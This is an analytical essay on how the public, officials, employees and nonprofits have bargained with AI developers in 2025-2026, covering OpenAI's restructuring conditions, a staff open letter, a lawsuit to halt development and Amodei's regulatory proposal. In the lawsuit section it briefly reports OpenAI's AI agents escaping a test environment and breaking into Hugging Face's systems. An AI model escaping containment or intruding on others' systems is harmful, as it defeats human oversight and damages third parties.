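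Vincent and colleagues base their case on the economics of copying. Competition pushes prices towards the cost of supplying one more unit, and for information that cost is close to zero. Someone who spends a year on an investigation may therefore earn almost nothing from selling it, however useful it is. Copyright and secrecy have kept prices up in the past. They argue that AI weakens these protections by making it easier to extract the value of a text without copying its exact words, and they fear that only very large companies will then be able to profit from new information.

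The main legal obstacle is antitrust law. Independent sellers who jointly set a price usually break it, even if each is far smaller than the buyer. Union bargaining has an exemption, which covers employed screenwriters but generally not freelance journalists or novelists. Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities to state which joint ventures are legal, or to create a "safe harbor", a set of conditions that would protect a group from prosecution. They also point to Parker immunity, a doctrine from a 1943 Supreme Court case that shields state policies from federal antitrust law. Under it, a US state could authorise and supervise joint bargaining.

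An exemption would not by itself give such groups much bargaining power. People would have to sign up, whereas the authors' class included everyone who didn't opt out. In the earlier Shapley calculation, a coalition of interchangeable suppliers gained only if more than 90 of 99 people joined. A developer can also ignore the coalition if it can legally train on copies from elsewhere, which is why Vincent and colleagues want producers to close off such access.

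The antitrust rule exists because a group that can raise the price of data may also shut out small developers and make AI services more expensive for everyone else. Vincent and colleagues reply that better-paid contributors would supply better data, which would improve the models. No large data coalition has yet tested this. Vincent and colleagues also doubt that regulation could achieve the same goals, because AI companies have so much political influence, but their own plan needs help from the governments those companies influence.

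### Two attorneys general and OpenAI

Someone who fears an unsafe AI system usually has no script or legal claim that the developer needs, but two public officials had something OpenAI needed.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In December 2024 it proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares in the new corporation but lost control of the business.

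A charity's directors can't simply give away its assets or abandon its purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, the state attorney general enforces this rule and can take a charity to court. Investors had made part of their funding conditional on the restructuring, so a long lawsuit would have been expensive. In effect, OpenAI needed both attorneys general to consent, so each was pivotal.

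In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The two attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go ahead in October 2025, on several conditions:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
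- The chair of that committee may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These conditions are more specific than anything the public had obtained from OpenAI before. But critics doubted that the nonprofit would be independent. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, and the conditions required only that at least two do not within a year. The nonprofit also received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, then worth around $130 billion, so it would lose about $13 billion if a safety delay cut the company's value by 10 per cent.

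Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, had asked both attorneys general to reject the stake altogether. On this view, they should have enforced OpenAI's original purpose instead of negotiating over how much of it would survive. Long before that request, the group was already urging California to investigate OpenAI. One piece of evidence it gave, in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, was that OpenAI no longer published details of how it trained its models.

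The two officials answer to voters in California and Delaware, who make up about half a per cent of the world's population. The charity's purpose covers everyone, so the officials had legal grounds to consider people in other countries, but those people could not reward or dismiss the officials. The officials' bargaining power also depended on how the developer happened to have started, since a developer founded as an ordinary company would not have needed their approval.

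Other states have since used consumer law, which applies to any company. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. In September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

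### The employees' open letter

A developer also needs its researchers. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by Willison's later count.

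The letter argues that the world may later need to slow down to gain time, though it does not ask anyone to slow down now. It argues that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to do it together, such as ways to check that others are keeping to an agreement.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

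| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. People like these would be very hard to replace, so they could have put real pressure on their employers by threatening to stop work, but they made no such threat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording. The letter was therefore closer to a joint request by staff and management than to a demand by workers.

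Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, called the letter's wording too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. Thezvi agrees that the danger deserved stronger language but defends the letter because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. The organisers, like a negotiator whose deal must be ratified, had to give up some content to win support.

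Two months later President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It created no new legal duties, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but not a fine. The president was the only party representing the general public. Two weeks earlier, he had called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

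### A lawsuit to stop development

Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The nonprofits want an order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

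The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, which also covers conduct that breaks other laws. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering computer systems. The nonprofits' evidence, much of it from the companies themselves, includes executives' warnings about the end of civilisation and an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

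Nobody elected these groups to act for the public, and they did not bring a class action. To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI's harms. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case about a doctors' association, so the argument has a reasonable chance. Persuading a judge to freeze an industry because of future risks will be much harder.

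If the court did grant the order, the nonprofits would have great bargaining power. The companies would have to win an appeal, get the law changed or negotiate, and the nonprofits could offer to accept a weaker order in return for safety measures. But they could not give up anyone else's right to sue. Florida or another campaign group could still bring a case, so the companies would concede less in a settlement with four nonprofits than in one that bound the whole public. The authors' class could offer Anthropic a nearly complete release, which made the class's consent more valuable.

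The case is at an early stage, but the executives' own warnings are already before the court, and the companies will have to explain why those warnings do not justify an order against them.

### Amodei's plan

The most detailed proposal of 2026 came from a developer. In September Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but sets out five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, explains what each principle would require.

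| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before public release, and also when a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or approved outsiders, with power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent experts inside each company, with nearly the same access as employees |
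| A speed limit | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve the next one |
| Pacing | Safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and power to stop training or use if a company falls short |

The law would apply to companies at or near the frontier. States could set stricter rules in most cases, and a company that followed the rules could still be liable for negligence. If Congress passed it, a developer would need a regulator's permission for some steps that it can now take alone. The regulator would hold the power to refuse on the public's behalf, as the attorneys general did in OpenAI's restructuring.

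Anthropic has also taken some steps without waiting for a law. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next generation. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. The gap is not surprising, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and it is also the best argument for a law.

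David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, disputes that argument. In a September post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, since they set the pace of AI development. He added that they already had good reasons to do so, because dangerous products lead to lawsuits and unpredictable ones drive customers away.

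Anthropic's delay shows that Sacks is partly right, but his argument works better for short delays than for long ones. Suppose waiting saves a developer 4 in expected lawsuits and lost customers. It will wait six weeks if that costs 2, but not six months if that costs 10 because its rivals carry on. If its rivals also waited and the cost of six months fell to 3, it would wait. Sacks suggested that the two leaders agree not to build superintelligence, but also accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. Without some legal protection, such an agreement could expose them to the charge of forming one.

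Sacks also accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Critics use the term for two different worries about Amodei's plan.

The rules could protect Anthropic from competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, written before the November essay, argues that only large companies could afford to comply. The November plan would exempt small companies far from the frontier, but they would have to pay to comply just as they became serious competitors. The article also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture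 $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Having the government choose and pay the evaluators would address much of the concern about their independence.

The other worry is that the rules would be too weak to restrain Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes two researchers who fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because nobody can yet reliably test how dangerous a model will become. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration.

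Anthropic's lobbying gives this second worry some support. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that the company had shared with several congressional offices. According to Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, it is the only federal bill Anthropic has backed, and it contained none of the strong measures in Amodei's essay. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that he also promised to revise the part on state laws.

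Whoever writes the first draft has some of an agenda setter's power. Overriding state laws would also change the default that applies if later federal rules fail. To test Amodei's sincerity, Bullock proposes that someone else write a strong bill based on the essay and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

Congress already has other proposals to consider. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the bipartisan Frontier Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. None of these had become law by the end of November.

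### What the public wants, and whether it votes on it

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the view that voters in those elections had shown they were "unhappy about AI". That may be true, but voters were also choosing between parties on prices, immigration and President Trump, so the result alone cannot show how many would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

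Polls measure opinion on AI more directly. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80 per cent of Americans preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. In an autumn 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

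The wording of the questions affects what these numbers mean. Gallup's question combined safety with data security, so someone who cared only about privacy would also have chosen the rules. The institute's figure includes both people who would accept superhuman AI one day and people who never would. Neither question specified how long a delay would last or whether it might hold up a medical treatment. Both polls predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

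Even a large majority may have little influence if few people base their vote on the issue. Suppose that 80 of 100 voters want stricter AI rules and 20 do not, but only three of the 80 and two of the 20 would switch parties over this issue. A candidate who supports the rules makes a net gain of only one vote, and a donation from an AI company might be worth more than that.

### Comparing the cases

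The groups with something to withhold have obtained more so far.

| Who acted | What they could withhold | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild | Work on new scripts | Binding limits on studios' use of AI |
| Authors' class | Release from legal claims | $1.5 billion, with appeals filed |
| Two attorneys general | Consent to a restructuring | Conditions on OpenAI's governance |
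| AI company employees | Their work, but they made no threat | Endorsements from two companies |
| Four nonprofits | Nothing, unless a court rules for them | A pending lawsuit |

This fits the bargaining models, but five cases cannot prove them right. The table has no comparison group of similar disputes in which the public had less power or did not organise. The groups also wanted different things. A studio gives up little by promising to credit a human writer, while a developer that stops training may lose its lead, so even employees with a credible strike threat might have failed to win a halt to training.

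Known negotiations also make organising look more successful than it is, because journalists report lawsuits and signed agreements but rarely cover communities that never found a lawyer or groups of freelancers that gave up before they started.

It is often unclear what a developer would have done without government pressure. After Florida's September filing, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models. The filing may not have caused the pause, because in late July thezvi had already reported a remark by Altman that the company had at least partly halted such work. The Hugging Face incident could explain both statements. Similarly, OpenAI may have changed its plan and kept its nonprofit in control because the attorneys general made it do so, or because of public criticism and a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

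The authors' cases come closer to allowing a comparison. Authors sued Meta as well as Anthropic over books from pirate libraries, but Meta won the first ruling on fair use, and National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the case was still active in July 2026. Similar authors with similar complaints have thus had very different results. But the cases had different judges, and only the authors suing Anthropic had a certified class. Any of these differences could have mattered, as could how much each company feared a trial.
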